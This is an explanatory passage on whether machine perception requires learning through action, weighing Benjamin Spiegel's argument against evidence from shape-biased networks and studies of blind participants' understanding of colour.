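Some researchers think that a system has to learn to perceive by acting, and that better pictures and labels will not be enough. Benjamin Spiegel argues this in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). A person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because fridges are bigger than apples. A language model could reject it with a rule of grammar that allows "the apple" before "is in the fridge" but not "the fridge" before "is in the apple". With enough text, a model could learn a vast number of such rules without ever representing the size of anything.

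Spiegel suspects that language models work largely like this. He does not expect attaching an image encoder to solve the problem, because each part still learns from its own kind of data, and what a shared vector means depends on how the separate parts use it. He would rather train one perception system and one action system together through interaction with an environment. The psychologist James Gibson argued in 1979 that what an animal can do shapes what it perceives. Koepke and colleagues cite his argument as a reason to doubt that all systems will converge on one representation, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* also calls for a more active, task-based account.

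Acting on objects could help machines distinguish those with similar textures. A cat and a fur cushion may have the same texture in a photograph, but only the cat will walk away when a robot tries to pick it up. Video would sometimes show this too, but a robot can choose to test doubtful cases, while a network trained on video is limited to the cases its videos happen to include.

Spiegel offers no experiment that compares systems with and without action, and some evidence suggests that action is not strictly necessary. Networks trained on stylised photographs, or on pictures that imitate an infant's developing sight, relied much more on shape even though they could not act on anything. Bedny's blind participants understood a good deal about colour, which they could neither see nor feel. Action, like any other source of training data, also teaches a system only about the kinds of examples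 it encounters, so a robot that had only handled furry cats would still need to learn about hairless ones.
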